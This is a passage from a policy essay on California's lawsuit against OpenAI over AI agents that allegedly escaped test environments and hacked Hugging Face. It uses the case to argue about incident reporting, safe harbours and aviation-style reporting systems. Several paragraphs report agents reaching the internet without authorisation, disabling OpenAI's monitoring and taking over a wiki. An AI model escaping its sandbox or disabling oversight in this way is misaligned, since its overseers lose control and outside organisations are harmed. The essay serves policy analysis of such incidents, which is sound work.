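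The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people. California says the damage unsafe tests could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs their benefit to society. But the known intrusions affected a fairly small number of organisations, so the state has to rely heavily on possible future harm. OpenAI can also argue that it runs these tests to discover dangerous skills before it releases a model. The state's best answer is that a company can discover those skills without leaving its agents a way onto the internet.

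The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and return money it gained unfairly. It also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. The total could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. If the court counted 100,000 misled customers as separate violations, each defendant would owe $250 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, calculated by counting the company's misleading communications.

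NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) says the state is asking for monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists only penalties and court orders. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim for compensation.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other developers have had similar incidents, so it is reasonable for OpenAI to question whom the state chose to sue, but this doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. OpenAI's reply may even help the state, since a problem that every lab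 knows about is easier to foresee, although most of the other labs' cases became public only after July.

The two sides also disagree about the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. NPR reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) says Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to do so. No court had ruled on any of these allegations by late November.

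### Answering for it afterwards

The suit partly supports the case for a light-touch framework, because it shows that a state can sue an AI company even when no AI statute required the company to act differently. The same is true of harm by chatbots. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults. British Columbia has sued it over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

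But these suits give companies little advance notice of what they have to do. In June 2026, SB 53 had no rule on how closely to monitor a test. In November the state said OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate, and a court may take years to decide how much would have been enough. Other developers have to guess in the meantime, and they may never get a ruling if OpenAI settles.

The breadth of the Unfair Competition Law adds to the uncertainty. Four days before California sued, a group of advocacy organisations sued five AI companies, including OpenAI, under the same law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. As private plaintiffs, they must also show that they lost money or property. Companies now face demands under one statute both to improve monitoring and to stop development altogether, and an incident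 plan can meet only the first.

A lawsuit also comes too late to prevent the incident that caused it. California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face. A planning duty could have let an inspector ask in the spring about unmonitored tests.

### When candour becomes evidence

OpenAI disclosed in August the warnings its staff had missed before the attack. The complaint alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The Associated Press notes that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents had disabled its monitoring, and a later research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers can learn from these publications, but their lawyers can also see how the state has used them.

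Suppose a developer finds that an agent has reached the internet through a software store that staff had worried about for six weeks. If the developer reports exactly that, other companies will know to check their own stores. But it could instead report that an agent "briefly exceeded its intended permissions", which is true but too vague for anyone to learn from or to be of much use against the developer in court.

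Keeping quiet is also risky. Bonta argues that OpenAI's lack of transparency has hidden the extent of its violations. A cautious lawyer may still prefer a vague report to a candid one or none at all.

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours as a partial remedy, to encourage early and candid reports. A safe harbour is a legal promise not to use information reported in good faith against the reporter, or to limit how anyone uses it. By contrast, Illinois's exception for good-faith statements protects a company that makes an honest mistake in what it says, but gives no protection to a company that reports an incident truthfully.

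A safe harbour wouldn't have to replace compulsory reporting. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining three channels:

- Companies must report certain incidents.
- Companies and individuals may report others voluntarily.
- Members of the public, journalists and watchdogs can report what they see from outside.

They found that healthcare's reliance on voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. The public channel would suit AI well, because outsiders have discovered some of the incidents that companies didn't disclose, including OpenAI's takeover of the German wiki. A safe harbour would fit the voluntary channel best, since companies have to make compulsory reports anyway.

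Dixon and Frase also want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, and GovAI wants the same for the most serious ones. A public agency could choose its own questions, whereas OpenAI chose the researchers who studied its agents in July and agreed with them on which questions to leave out.

American transport law shows how an investigative agency can reduce the conflict between learning from an accident and assigning blame for it. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and recommends improvements. Plaintiffs seeking damages can't use its reports on the probable cause as evidence, but they can use the facts its investigators gathered, such as flight records. An airline therefore has somewhat less to fear from an investigator's opinion.

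### How pilots report their mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting system the following year, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA began receiving the reports instead. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* explains that NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter and keeps no copy of it. The FAA waives the fine for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or repeat offenders.

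Under a similar system for AI, OpenAI could have earned protection if it had reported by 5 June that its agents had accessed the internet without authorisation on 26 May. Other developers would then have had more than a month to check their own systems before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had no protection for the attack itself, which resembles an accident more than a near miss.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Aviation's system mainly protects individual pilots and other staff, whereas an AI safe harbour would protect companies worth billions. Removing the name from a report also gives less anonymity when there are only about 20 frontier developers, because a few technical details may reveal which one wrote it. If an AI safe harbour copied aviation's exclusion for repeat offenders unchanged, it might soon shut out the developers with the most incidents to report.

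### Protecting reports without protecting carelessness

A safe harbour could let a company ignore a known danger, wait for something to go wrong and then escape the consequences by filing a prompt report. Companies are also careful partly because they could be held liable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which assesses a proposed framework for the United States, treats liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for the framework's other obligations.

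How serious this objection is depends on what the law promises. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's server and the developer reports it the next day:

| What the safe harbour does | What the hospital can still do |
|---|---|
| Waives the state's fine | Sue, and use the report as evidence |
| Keeps the report out of court | Sue, using its own logs and any the court orders the developer to hand over |
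| Protects the developer from liability for the incident | Nothing |

Complete protection would be unfair to the hospital, which had no say in the developer's precautions, and would remove much of the developer's reason to take them. IAPS proposes protecting companies only from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system. The usual limits, such as a short deadline and exclusions for crimes and deliberate violations, would prevent some of the remaining abuse. A legislature could also require the company to fix the problem, and could remove its protection if it leaves something important out of its report.

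Waiving the fine for candid reporting is the easiest promise to defend, but the fines American states could waive are small. A developer that faces a $1 million fine from California and perhaps hundreds of millions in penalties under the Unfair Competition Law won't become candid because the state forgives the $1 million. To change the developer's behaviour, a safe harbour would have to restrict how plaintiffs and attorneys general use the report in suits under general law, and that restriction gives critics the most reason to worry about negligence.

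A pilot could start with near misses, because there is no victim to compensate. The law could keep these reports out of court but let the state and any later victims obtain the underlying logs. A plaintiff who knew what a report contained would also know which logs to request, so officials would have to remove identifying details before sharing the lessons with other developers. Officials could then check whether companies reported more near misses, and in enough detail for engineers elsewhere to act on them. If the reports stayed vague, the legislature could let the protection lapse.
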